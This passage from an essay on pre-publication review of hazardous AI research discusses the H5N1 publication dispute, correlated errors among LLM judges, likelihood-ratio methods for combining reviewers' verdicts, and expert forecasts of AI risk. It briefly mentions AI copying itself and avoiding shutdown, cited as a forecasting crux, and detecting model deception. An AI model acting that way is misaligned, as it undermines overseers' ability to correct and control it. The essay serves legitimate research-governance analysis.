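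In a third study, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues found that evaluators gave lower scores to proposals near their own expertise, and also to highly novel ones. They ran a grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, which produced 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The random assignment ruled out the explanation that friendly evaluators had received better proposals.

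These findings are compatible if knowing a subject helps reviewers notice flaws that others miss, but belonging to the author's school leads them to accept assumptions that outsiders would question. If so, an author who wants a demanding reviewer should look for someone who knows the subject but learned it elsewhere. The penalty for novelty is a concern for publication decisions because a reviewer who doubts that an unfamiliar idea will work will probably also doubt that it could do harm.

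Mixing schools has a drawback too. In *How Values and Uncertainty Shape Scientific Advance in Peer Review*, Smith, Kennard and colleagues (2025) found that when reviewers brought different viewpoints, editors became less certain about the work and sided with the most negative reviewer. A lab that also sided with the most negative reviewer would publish less with a varied pool, even if no single reviewer had become more cautious.

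### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In the unusually well-documented dispute over two bird flu papers, different groups of experts reviewed the same dangerous results. About 60% of people known to have caught the H5N1 virus had died, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011, two teams separately altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might behave in humans. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison sent his to *Nature*.

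White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns, and the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* lists 25 voting seats on the board, with expertise ranging from microbiology and public health to law enforcement and scientific publishing. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who served on the board, reports in *H5N1* (2014) that the board and its working group spent hundreds of hours on the two papers.

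In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general findings but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Its members wrote in an article, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), that the potential harm was "of unusually high magnitude". Their advice was not binding, and the plan relied on somebody creating a secure way to send the full details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

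In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) gathered 22 people in Geneva to discuss the same work. Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* describes them as "mainly flu researchers". CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reports that the group included Fouchier and Kawaoka, editors from both journals and representatives of the US institute that had funded the studies. Keiji Fukuda, the WHO official who led the meeting, later explained in a message quoted in CIDRAP News' *Biosecurity panel chief voices mixed reaction to WHO meeting* (2012) that most participants had played some part in the research or in supplying the original viruses, or might help to carry out a solution. He also wrote that the meeting started from the premise that research and access to information were essential.

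The Geneva group favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The only two participants who disagreed were Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the institute that had funded the work. Fauci's dissent shows that a reviewer's position doesn't always predict the verdict.

The group had substantial reasons. It expected the list of mutations to help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature. It also thought redaction wouldn't work, because the methods were standard and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Nobody had a practical way to share the details with only some people. The biodefence expert Richard Ebright pointed out to Butler that many flu researchers had already seen the papers, and *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* reports that Fouchier had presented his work at a conference in Malta the previous September.

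Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, objected that society, not experts with "a horse in the race", should decide how safe is safe enough, because that is a question of values. He also thought the WHO had an interest in protecting its fragile agreement on sharing virus samples between countries. Keim, more mildly, called the flu scientists' opinion crucial but said they were only part of the community that needed a say.

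The US government then asked the NSABB to look at revised manuscripts. The board met on 29 and 30 March and unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some further scientific clarification.

Both sides of the vote had read the same manuscript but disagreed about what it showed. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority concluded that Fouchier's virus could spread this way and appeared to be as harmful as the natural strain. It also doubted the benefits, because health authorities weren't equipped to spot a highly transmissible strain before it spread, and the laboratory mutations might distract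 them from more important natural ones.

Two weeks later someone leaked a letter from one of the six, Michael Osterholm. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes the letter, though it appeared in CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes. He wrote that officials at NIH had chosen an agenda and speakers "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", but added that he wasn't suggesting a sinister motive. The experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same kind of research, so the decision would affect them. Osterholm wanted the board to hear from "disinterested subject matter experts" instead. He also complained that nobody from frontline surveillance had spoken and that the secret security briefing was nearly useless.

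NIH rejected the accusation. Amy Patterson, an NIH official, replied that the board members were themselves impartial experts and that Osterholm had received the draft agenda a week before the meeting and had not commented on it (CIDRAP News, *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, 2012). She said a US agriculture official and a senior WHO official had represented surveillance. The WHO official held Fukuda's post, so at least one of the people informing the board had led the Geneva meeting. Osterholm said he had suggested other experts, according to Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, but Patterson said NIH had received no names from him.

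Too much changed between December and March to conclude that a broad panel saw the danger and a panel of flu researchers then persuaded it otherwise. The authors had clarified their findings and added data, and the board had new unpublished information about how the virus was evolving in nature. Maher reports that officials had also in effect ruled out redaction, leaving the board to choose between full publication and none. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that the failure to find a way to share redacted details was part of the reason for the switch. A member could therefore have voted for redaction in December and publication in March without becoming any less worried.

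The difference between the NSABB in December and the Geneva group in February is better evidence that composition matters, because both could consider redaction. But the groups also differed in other ways, since the Geneva group had heard the authors explain their work, had seen extra data, and had narrower instructions.

Each group seems to have missed something the other understood. The biosecurity board recommended a system for restricted sharing that nobody knew how to build, and the flu researchers quickly saw the difficulty. But the flu researchers were poorly placed to judge who might misuse the work, and most of them would benefit if research like this continued. Ehrlich later proposed an independent commission with its own staff and budget, and members from varied backgrounds, including some to represent the public. Under the proposal, an agency that had funded the research under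 review could take only a limited part in the discussion. Such a commission would address Osterholm's complaint better than adding a few outsiders to the board, because he objected mainly to who had briefed the members.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The case can't show which group was right, since nobody knows what would have happened if the details had stayed secret.

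### When reviewers defer to the same people

Reviewers can also share errors because they all rely on one person's opinion. An example comes from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and supports much of the work on AI safety. Some people working on its efforts to prevent engineered pandemics have complained that junior researchers defer to a few senior figures without understanding their reasons. These senior figures often can't explain why a topic is too dangerous to discuss, because the explanation could itself be an information hazard. They also disagree about which topics are too dangerous. One large funder has greatly influenced who enters the field, and its staff have had little time to explain their thinking.

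According to these critics, the result is a short list of approved ideas. Newcomers ask each other whether they will work on protective equipment or on killing germs with ultraviolet light, as if those were the only options. Sympathetic academics outside the movement can't check the reasoning either, and some find this suspicious.

Suppose five reviewers each adopt the same mentor's opinion 70% of the time and otherwise form their own, and everyone is equally accurate. Any two of them both repeat the mentor in 49% of cases, so the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.49, and the five are equivalent to only 1.7 independent reviewers. The team would lose little by instead asking only the mentor and one person who had never met the mentor.

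These complaints are the impressions of a few people, some of them anonymous, and nobody has measured how common the deference is. A grantmaker in the field replied that much of the secrecy has ordinary causes, such as lack of time and worries about offending donors. Deferring can also be sensible if the senior person knows more.

AI safety has much more open debate than the biosecurity community, whose critics often cite it as the better example. But reviewing a hazardous result recreates the conditions that encourage deference. Only a few people see the paper, they can't discuss it freely, and some of them will have heard what a respected colleague thinks. A team could ask its reviewers which parts of their verdict they worked out themselves and which they took from someone else. If three reviewers name the same person, the team should count that as one opinion.

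### Would AI models be more independent?

A lab with few outside reviewers to choose from can consult several AI models in an afternoon, and the models have no friends in the field or careers to protect. But a panel of models is much less useful than you would expect from its size.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. Some of this overlap may be because certain wrong answers are tempting to anyone. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. A lab that consults the best model from each of three companies will therefore get less variety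 than it might expect.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula above to nine models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6.

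The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% if they had been independent. Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, and the two models with the most similar errors came from Anthropic and Google. When Kohli asked the models to reason step by step, their errors became more alike.

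People did better, but by Kohli's rough estimate, ten human annotators were still worth only four to six independent ones across three sets of questions. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the "right" answer was whatever most people said. If the models consistently read a sentence more literally than people do, Kohli's method would count that as a shared error.

The models in Kohli's study are old, but newer evidence is similar. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026) compared ordinary language models with a different kind of AI judge and found that their errors were also correlated. Using each company's more advanced models didn't remove the correlation. The paper suggests several causes, including similar training and a shared tendency to give top marks rarely, but its data can't distinguish between them.

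These studies don't show whether AI models would miss the same dangers as AI safety researchers. If they miss different ones, adding one model to a human panel could be very useful, but a second or third would add little. Models may have absorbed some of the community's assumptions, though, because they learn from text that includes its papers and forum posts. A model is more likely to share the author's blind spots if the author also used it to do the research, as Anthropic did for its attack on HAWK. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge tends to accept a wrong answer when it would have given that answer itself. A lab would do better to ask a model that had no part in the work. It should also run the model on its own computers, because sending the paper to a competitor's service would reveal the result.

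### Can outsiders know enough?

Insiders can reply that someone from outside the field won't understand a result well enough to see how anyone could use it. Li found that the NIH reviewers who knew an area best were the best at judging its projects, which supports this reply. The bird flu case supports it too, because the flu researchers knew that the methods were too well known to hide. A biosecurity expert who has never trained a neural network may not be able to tell a harmless finding from one that would halve the cost of training.

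But an outsider doesn't have to be as accurate as an insider to be worth adding. Five insiders whose errors correlate at 0.5 are together worth 1.67 independent reviewers, and a sixth would raise that to only 1.71. Adding an equally accurate outsider instead, whose errors correlate with the insiders' at 0.2, would raise it to 2.14 if the team gave the outsider's estimate a third of the weight. That is more than any number of these insiders could reach.

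If the variance of the outsider's errors were twice an insider's, the group would still be worth 1.82, provided the team gave the outsider less weight. The sixth insider becomes the better choice only when the outsider's variance is more than about three times an insider's. The correlation of 0.2 is only an assumption, and the calculation doesn't apply to someone who can't follow the paper at all. The calculation also leaves out any bias that all the insiders share, which would be another reason to ask an outsider.

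The kind of outsider the team asks also matters. Osterholm wanted disinterested experts who understood the techniques but didn't depend on that line of research. For an interpretability result, that might be an engineer who has trained large models but has never worked on safety, or an academic who studies the economics of AI progress. A cybercrime investigator might know little about neural networks but a lot about which tools criminals bother to use. None of them could review the whole paper alone, but each could answer part of the question better than another interpretability researcher.

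Outsiders will still need someone to explain the result to them, and if only the author does so, they may accept the author's assumptions along with the facts. The team could ask a second specialist, preferably one who doubts that the paper should be published, to brief them separately. The outsiders should also be able to choose whom else to question, within the limits of secrecy, because an author can't suggest an expert on a danger that the author hasn't noticed.

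## What can be done when reviewers hold very different views of AI risk?

A team that uses outside reviewers to catch what it misses will eventually get opposite recommendations on the same paper. The reviewers may have noticed different things in the paper, or they may have read it the same way but already disagreed about AI.

Suppose two reviewers follow the same rule of withholding a paper if publishing it has more than a 5% chance of doing serious harm. Before reading a paper of this kind, the first reviewer, who worries a lot about AI, puts that chance at 20%, while the second puts it at 0.1%. These initial estimates are their priors.

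What they find in the paper then moves them up or down, and the likelihood ratio measures how far. It is how many times more probable the paper's contents would be if publication were harmful than if it were harmless. A ratio of 5 means that contents like these turn up five times as often in harmful papers as in harmless ones. A ratio of 1 means that reading the paper taught the reviewer nothing about the danger, and a ratio below 1 is reassuring. The two numbers combine by simple multiplication:

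new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A ratio of 5 raises those odds to 1.25, a chance of 56%. The 5% limit is odds of 1 to 19, or about 0.053. The worried reviewer therefore withholds any paper with a ratio above 0.053/0.25, or 0.21, while the relaxed reviewer withholds only those above 0.053/0.001, or 53.

| Likelihood ratio | Worried reviewer (prior 20%) | Relaxed reviewer (prior 0.1%) | A team with a prior of 2% |
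|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.8%, publish | 0.02%, publish | 0.4%, publish |
| 1 | 20%, withhold | 0.1%, publish | 2%, publish |
| 5 | 56%, withhold | 0.5%, publish | 9%, withhold |
| 60 | 94%, withhold | 5.7%, withhold | 55%, withhold |

Nearly every real paper will fall between 0.21 and 53, where the worried reviewer objects and the relaxed one approves, so the team could have predicted both verdicts without sending anyone the paper. For both reviewers to object, a paper would have to contain something like a working recipe for a weapon.

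### Asking for the ratio instead of a verdict

A team can ask each reviewer for the likelihood ratio and let whoever makes the decision supply the prior. In the third row of the table, the two reviewers give opposite verdicts although they agree completely about the paper. If the team asked them for ratios, both would answer 5. With its own prior of 2%, the team would then put the chance of harm at about 9% and hold the paper back.

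Few people think in likelihood ratios, but a team can work out a reviewer's ratio from two questions. Before sending the paper, it asks the reviewer how likely a paper of this kind is to do harm, and it asks again once the reviewer has read it. A reviewer who goes from 20% to 56% and one who goes from 0.1% to 0.5% have both multiplied their odds by about 5. The team needs to divide the odds and not the percentages, which would give 2.8 for the first reviewer and 5 for the second. The team and the reviewers also need to mean the same thing by "a paper of this kind". If the team sends out only the papers that already worry it, a first estimate based on all of its papers will be too low.

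Forensic scientists often divide the work this way. They tell a court how much more probable a DNA match would be if the suspect had left the sample than if a stranger had, and leave the other evidence to the judge or jury. They can look up how common a DNA profile is, but a reviewer's ratio is an educated guess because nobody has a database of papers that turned out to be harmful.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. If the team had started at 1% instead of 2%, its final estimate for the same paper would have been 4.8%, and it would have published the paper. An author who wants to publish has a reason to pick the lower number, and outside review is supposed to correct this sort of bias. Someone other than the author should therefore set the prior, in writing, before the reviews come back.

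The team can also work out the prior at which its decision would change. That prior is about 1% for a ratio of 5 and below 0.1% for a ratio of 60. In the second case, even the relaxed reviewer would object, so nobody needs to argue about priors.

Ratios may also make it easier for reviewers to speak up, because a reviewer can report a ratio of 3 without contradicting a field that thinks the paper is probably safe. But reviewers would still face the reputational pressures that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe. In their theory, an expert can credibly convey the direction of the evidence but not its strength, and a reviewer who gives a ratio has to report the strength too.

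### How far apart the experts are

Forecasting studies have found gaps about as large as the one between 20% and 0.1%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people, about half of them specialists in those threats and the rest superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then specialists and superforecasters debated separately, and finally they debated in mixed groups. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

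*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes a tournament that rewarded people for persuading each other. Their views barely converged after months of debate, and they disagreed most about AI. This is puzzling in theory, because a theorem by Robert Aumann, cited by Bostrom and colleagues, shows that rational people with identical priors can't disagree once their current estimates are common knowledge. Bostrom and colleagues add that the assumption of identical priors is doubtful in practice, and the tournament results suggest that they are right.

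The institute tried again in the spring of 2023 with a smaller, more intensive project. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks the two sides read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

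The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even some of this movement had little to do with the debate. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after GPT-4's release.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. They also agreed that powerful AI is likely, both giving it about a 90% chance by 2100. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the large mammals that died out when humans arrived and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but Rosenberg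 and colleagues expect the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

These forecasters were predicting what will happen to humanity, not the effect of a particular paper. Somebody who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe can still think that most papers are harmless. But the two judgments are closely linked when the concern is that a paper will speed up AI capabilities, because bringing powerful AI forward by a month matters much more to someone who expects it to go badly.

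Scientists in other fields also tend to keep their opinions after working with an opponent, though perhaps less stubbornly. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had done so reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Some had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. Reviewers could likewise try to identify the conditions under which each of their views would be right. A reviewer who says "This is dangerous if the method works on large models" gives the team something to check, even if nobody changes their mind.

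Neither side has a better forecasting record so far, so track records are not yet a reason to give one side's views more weight. The follow-up report *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. Even if one group had been more accurate, that would have been only weak evidence about whose forecasts for 2100 are better.

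### Where the two sides do agree

A small pilot survey from 2025 is more encouraging about the remedy. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people with experience of AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times faster before 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to suppose that AI systems had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%, so learning of that one result would remove most of the two groups' disagreement about speed.

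The survey also covered four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration didn't remove this disagreement about consequences, but both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions. They therefore treated the same hypothetical news as about equally strong evidence, which is what the likelihood-ratio approach requires.

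The pilot had only 18 participants, their answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or more, and the news was about AI as a whole, not a particular paper. Still, the pilot suggests asking reviewers separately how much a result would speed up AI and how bad that would be. Reviewers may come to agree on the first question, but their answers to the second will mostly reflect what they already believed.

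Larger panels also disagree substantially, sometimes on questions where a team would not expect it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 339 experts on AI's abilities, use and effects. Disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51% of the total variation, and each forecaster's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. A quarter of the experts expected drugs discovered with AI to bring in more than half of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10%.

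The panel's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts made very similar forecasts on average. A lab that picks one reviewer from each profession may therefore get a wider range of knowledge but still have reviewers who expect similar things from AI. To find reviewers with different expectations, it would do better to ask candidates directly.

Reviewers' familiarity with AI safety may predict their views on risk better than their profession does. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about the field's basic ideas were also the least worried about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or worried people may be more likely to learn them. A short briefing could help a reviewer who is new to the arguments, but it is unlikely to change the mind of anyone like the sceptics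 in the adversarial collaboration, who knew the arguments well and still put the risk at 0.12%.

People also disagree less about smaller disasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the panel estimated the chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62%, and the median superforecaster said 70%. A team could therefore ask its reviewers whether a paper would make a serious cyberattack easier, which they can discuss without first agreeing on how likely AI is to end the world.

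In the same survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. So different expectations about the speed of progress explain some of the disagreement about danger. But this fivefold difference is much smaller than the gap in the adversarial collaboration, where the worried group's forecast was more than 160 times the sceptics'.

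### When reviewers disagree about the paper itself

Likelihood ratios only help if reviewers who read the same paper report roughly the same ratio, and they may not. If the team starts with a prior of 2% and sets a limit of 5%, any ratio above about 2.6 would put its estimate over the limit. A reviewer who reports 2 would raise the team's estimate to 4%, and one who reports 10 would raise it to 17%, so the team would still have to choose between the reviewers.

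People who all worry about AI can still disagree about what to publish, as the opinions Hobbhahn and Chan collected on interpretability research show. One contributor thought it was straightforwardly good to publish almost all of it. Another, Lucius, argued that the field had not helped capabilities much so far because it was still not good at understanding models. He thought anyone who understood a model well enough to detect deception would probably also know how to make it far more capable. He wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements before they needed them.

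Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, pointed out that many methods make a network easier to understand but also make it perform worse, and he thought it especially important to publish those. For risky work, he wanted researchers who would not profit from any windfall. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ideally have created a large community whose members shared everything with each other and nothing with outsiders, and promised not to use their findings to advance capabilities.

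These people differ in both their priors and their theories of how AI advances. Lucius and Casper would probably report different ratios for the same paper on the inner structure of language models, because Lucius expects understanding to produce better designs and Casper has mostly seen it reduce performance.

The same problem arose over work that people had already read, in the comments under Hobbhahn and Chan's post. One commenter thought Anthropic's research on the internal circuits of language models was great and was glad to have read it, but thought publishing it had probably been "pretty harmful". Another replied that such work could attract many researchers to interpretability. The first answered that it also attracts people to improving the models, and gave the example of Hyena, an attempt to improve on the standard design of language models. They agreed that good papers attract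 clever people but disagreed about what those people would do next.

A team can make progress by asking reviewers for the reasons behind their ratios. If one reviewer says 10 because a large lab could use the method within a month, and another says 2 because the large labs already have it, they disagree about a fact, and the team may be able to settle it by asking one more person. If the reviewers disagree about whether understanding usually leads to capabilities, no fact about the paper will resolve the disagreement, and the team should treat that belief as another prior.

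The team should also not multiply the reviewers' ratios together. If two reviewers each report 5 after noticing the same dangerous paragraph, the team has only one piece of evidence, and multiplying their ratios to get 25 would wrongly raise the chance of harm from 9% to 34%.

Some reviewers will object that they can't honestly give a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, so probability isn't always the best tool. For example, if a die has a star on one side, no star on two, and three sides nobody has checked, the chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6. Reporting both numbers is more informative than reporting one in between.

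A reviewer could do the same and say that the ratio is at least 2 but might be 20. With a 2% prior, the chance of harm would then be between 4% and 29%. Finding out more would be worth some delay, although the range doesn't settle what the team should do. If the range had been 0.5 to 2, the team could publish without waiting.

### Disagreement about openness

The 5% limit also depends on the reviewer's values rather than on the paper. It suits someone who thinks publishing a harmful paper is 19 times as bad as withholding a harmless one. A reviewer who cares more about open science might say it is only four times as bad, which raises the limit to 20%. With the same prior of 2% and ratio of 5, this reviewer would publish.

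Differences in values can also lead reviewers with different forecasts to similar decisions. Several sceptics in the adversarial collaboration considered their own forecasts alarmingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A reviewer who thinks harm is unlikely but tolerates very little risk may withhold many of the same papers as one who thinks harm is likely but tolerates more risk.

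The best evidence on what AI researchers in general want is old. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed 524 people in autumn 2019 who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of those surveyed, 59% agreed that research institutions should have a strong norm of seriously discussing the ethical implications of work before publishing it, and 33% disagreed. Support was stronger among those who knew more about AI safety and those who wanted the field to prioritize it more.

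People who volunteer to review dangerous papers will therefore probably worry about AI more than their colleagues do, but they won't necessarily favor secrecy. Zhang and colleagues found no significant link between either measure of interest in safety and how openly people thought researchers should share their work. Only 17% of those contacted took part, and opinions may well have changed since ChatGPT's release, but the finding is still a reason not to guess reviewers' verdicts from how much they worry about AI.

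The respondents' views also depended on what would be shared. 84% thought that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same about the trained model. Two reviewers who give opposite answers on whether to publish may both accept a paper without the code or the model. A team should ask about each part separately before concluding that its reviewers are deadlocked.

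A smaller exercise from the same year found no majority position. Shortly after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the full version, the Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups, invited researchers to a dinner and had them play the review panel of an imaginary company. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley report in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* that the 20 who answered a survey afterwards divided into three sizeable groups. One favoured openness in almost all cases, one thought review before publication might be useful, and one preferred sharing within trusted circles. They agreed, however, that any restrictions should follow a common standard, instead of each organisation inventing its own. A limit like the 5% above would be sensible to standardise, because it is a choice about values and a lab can make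 it before any particular paper is in dispute.

### Telling disagreement from noise

Two reviewers sometimes disagree for minor reasons, such as one being tired or happening to know a related paper. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS measured how often such differences change decisions by secretly sending about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of the 882 papers they analysed. Committees choosing at random would have disagreed on about 35%. Each committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted.

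Many of these papers were borderline. When the organisers showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews, the leaders said in 48% of their answers that the decision could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in only 7% did they think the other committee had been right. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite conclusions, so agreement within one committee doesn't guarantee that another would agree.

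The experiment also produced a little evidence about judgements of harm, because reviewers could flag a paper for a separate ethics review. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22. Only three papers were on both lists, though that is more than the one or fewer expected by chance. The flags covered matters such as privacy and discrimination as well as dangerous uses, and reviewers were unsure what to flag. A lab that asks whether a paper is "risky" without defining the word should expect the same confusion.

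Reviewers may disagree because their judgments are noisy or because they have different priors, and a team needs to know which, because the remedies differ. Averaging more opinions reduces noise but doesn't resolve a gap in priors, since the average still depends on how many worried and relaxed people the team happened to invite. Asking reviewers for likelihood ratios addresses the gap in priors but doesn't reduce the noise.

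The simplest way to find out why reviewers disagree is to give them all the same 20 old papers. If two reviewers disagree because of noise, each will be stricter than the other on some of the papers. If one wants to withhold 17 papers and the other wants to withhold two, they have different priors or different limits on acceptable risk, and the team can adjust for that. The organisers of NeurIPS 2014 made a similar adjustment to ordinary review scores, correcting for differences in how reviewers used the scale (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). Reviewers still disagreed a lot after the correction, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half of the variation in scores came from reviewers' subjective opinions. Adjusting for strictness should therefore help a lab, but its reviewers will still disagree about some papers.

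### Is it worth asking someone who disagrees?

In *Opinions as Incentives* (2009), the economists Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik give a reason for a lab to consult some people who don't share its prior, even though consulting only people who do would avoid most of these difficulties. In their model, an adviser and a decision-maker want the same outcome but start with different opinions about the facts. The adviser chooses how hard to look for evidence, and can then show or hide it but can't invent it.

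An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker works harder, both because the adviser expects the evidence to change the decision-maker's mind and because the decision-maker will suspect an adviser who reports nothing of hiding something. But the adviser will in fact hide findings that support the decision-maker's original opinion. Che and Kartik show that a decision-maker with a wide choice of advisers should still pick one with a somewhat different opinion. They also find that handing the decision over to the adviser can reduce the adviser's effort, because the adviser no longer needs to persuade anyone. This counts against giving such a reviewer a veto.

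Suppose a team with a 2% prior asks the worried reviewer to examine a new training method. This reviewer will probably search hard for ways to misuse it, but if they find that the large labs have already used the method for a year, they may not mention it. The relaxed reviewer has good reason to look for that fact and report it. Asking both reviewers, and showing each the other's evidence, should bring out more evidence than asking two people who agree with the team.

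The model is too optimistic in one respect, because reviewers can exaggerate a likelihood ratio more easily than they can invent a fact about which labs use a method. A worried reviewer who knows that the team's decision depends on whether the ratio exceeds 2.6 can report 10. The team should not tell reviewers its prior or its limit until they have answered, and it should give little weight to a high ratio that comes without specific reasons.

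In *Communication with Unknown Perspectives* (2016), Rajiv Sethi and Muhamet Yildiz studied how listeners interpret experts whose prior beliefs they don't know. An expert's opinion mixes prior beliefs with what the expert has learned, so a listener who wants only what was learned has to remove the effect of the prior beliefs. If a reviewer puts the chance of harm at 50% after reading a paper, the reviewer's odds of harm rose by a factor of 4 from a starting point of 20%, but by a factor of 49 from a starting point of 2%. A listener who doesn't know the starting point can't tell whether the reviewer saw strong evidence or was already worried.

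In their model, s is the variance of the error in the expert's evidence, and v is the variance of the listener's uncertainty about the expert's prior belief, both measured relative to how uncertain the expert was at the start. The listener can recover the evidence with an error variance of s + s²v. This error variance is 3 for a well-informed stranger with s = 1 and v = 2. It is 2 for a familiar reviewer whose evidence is twice as noisy, with s = 2 and v = 0, so the familiar reviewer is the better person to ask. The second term shrinks quickly as s falls, because experts with excellent evidence rely less on what they believed before.

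Sethi and Yildiz also show that people may settle on a few familiar experts and ignore better-informed strangers, because listening to someone makes them easier to understand and so more attractive to listen to again. A lab that has worked with the same three reviewers for years will find a newcomer's objections harder to interpret than theirs. Having the newcomer judge the 20 old papers would help here as well, because the lab can learn how that person thinks before it has anything dangerous to show.

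## How many reviewers should there be, and how should their verdicts be combined?

Every extra reviewer is one more person who could leak the result. Conjecture justified its secrecy rules with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.95^30, or 21%. At 99% per person it is 74%, and at 90% it is 4%. With five people at 95% each, it is 77%.

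Each added reviewer improves the verdict by less than the one before. In the table, each reviewer is right about 70% of papers and the majority decides. In the last column, the reviewers also share the blind spot from the earlier example, so they are all wrong about the same 20% of papers.

| Reviewers | All keep the secret | Majority is right (independent errors) | Dangerous paper withheld and still secret (independent errors) | Dangerous paper withheld and still secret (shared blind spot) |
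|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 70% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 86% | 78% | 67% | 66% |
| 5 | 77% | 84% | 65% | 61% |
| 9 | 63% | 90% | 57% | 50% |
| 15 | 46% | 95% | 44% | 37% |

A leak does little harm if the team publishes the paper anyway, so the last two columns cover the papers for which secrecy matters. For those papers, a team gains almost nothing by going from one reviewer to three and loses a lot by going beyond five. If each reviewer is 99% reliable, the best number of reviewers rises to 11 if their errors are independent and to five if they share the blind spot.

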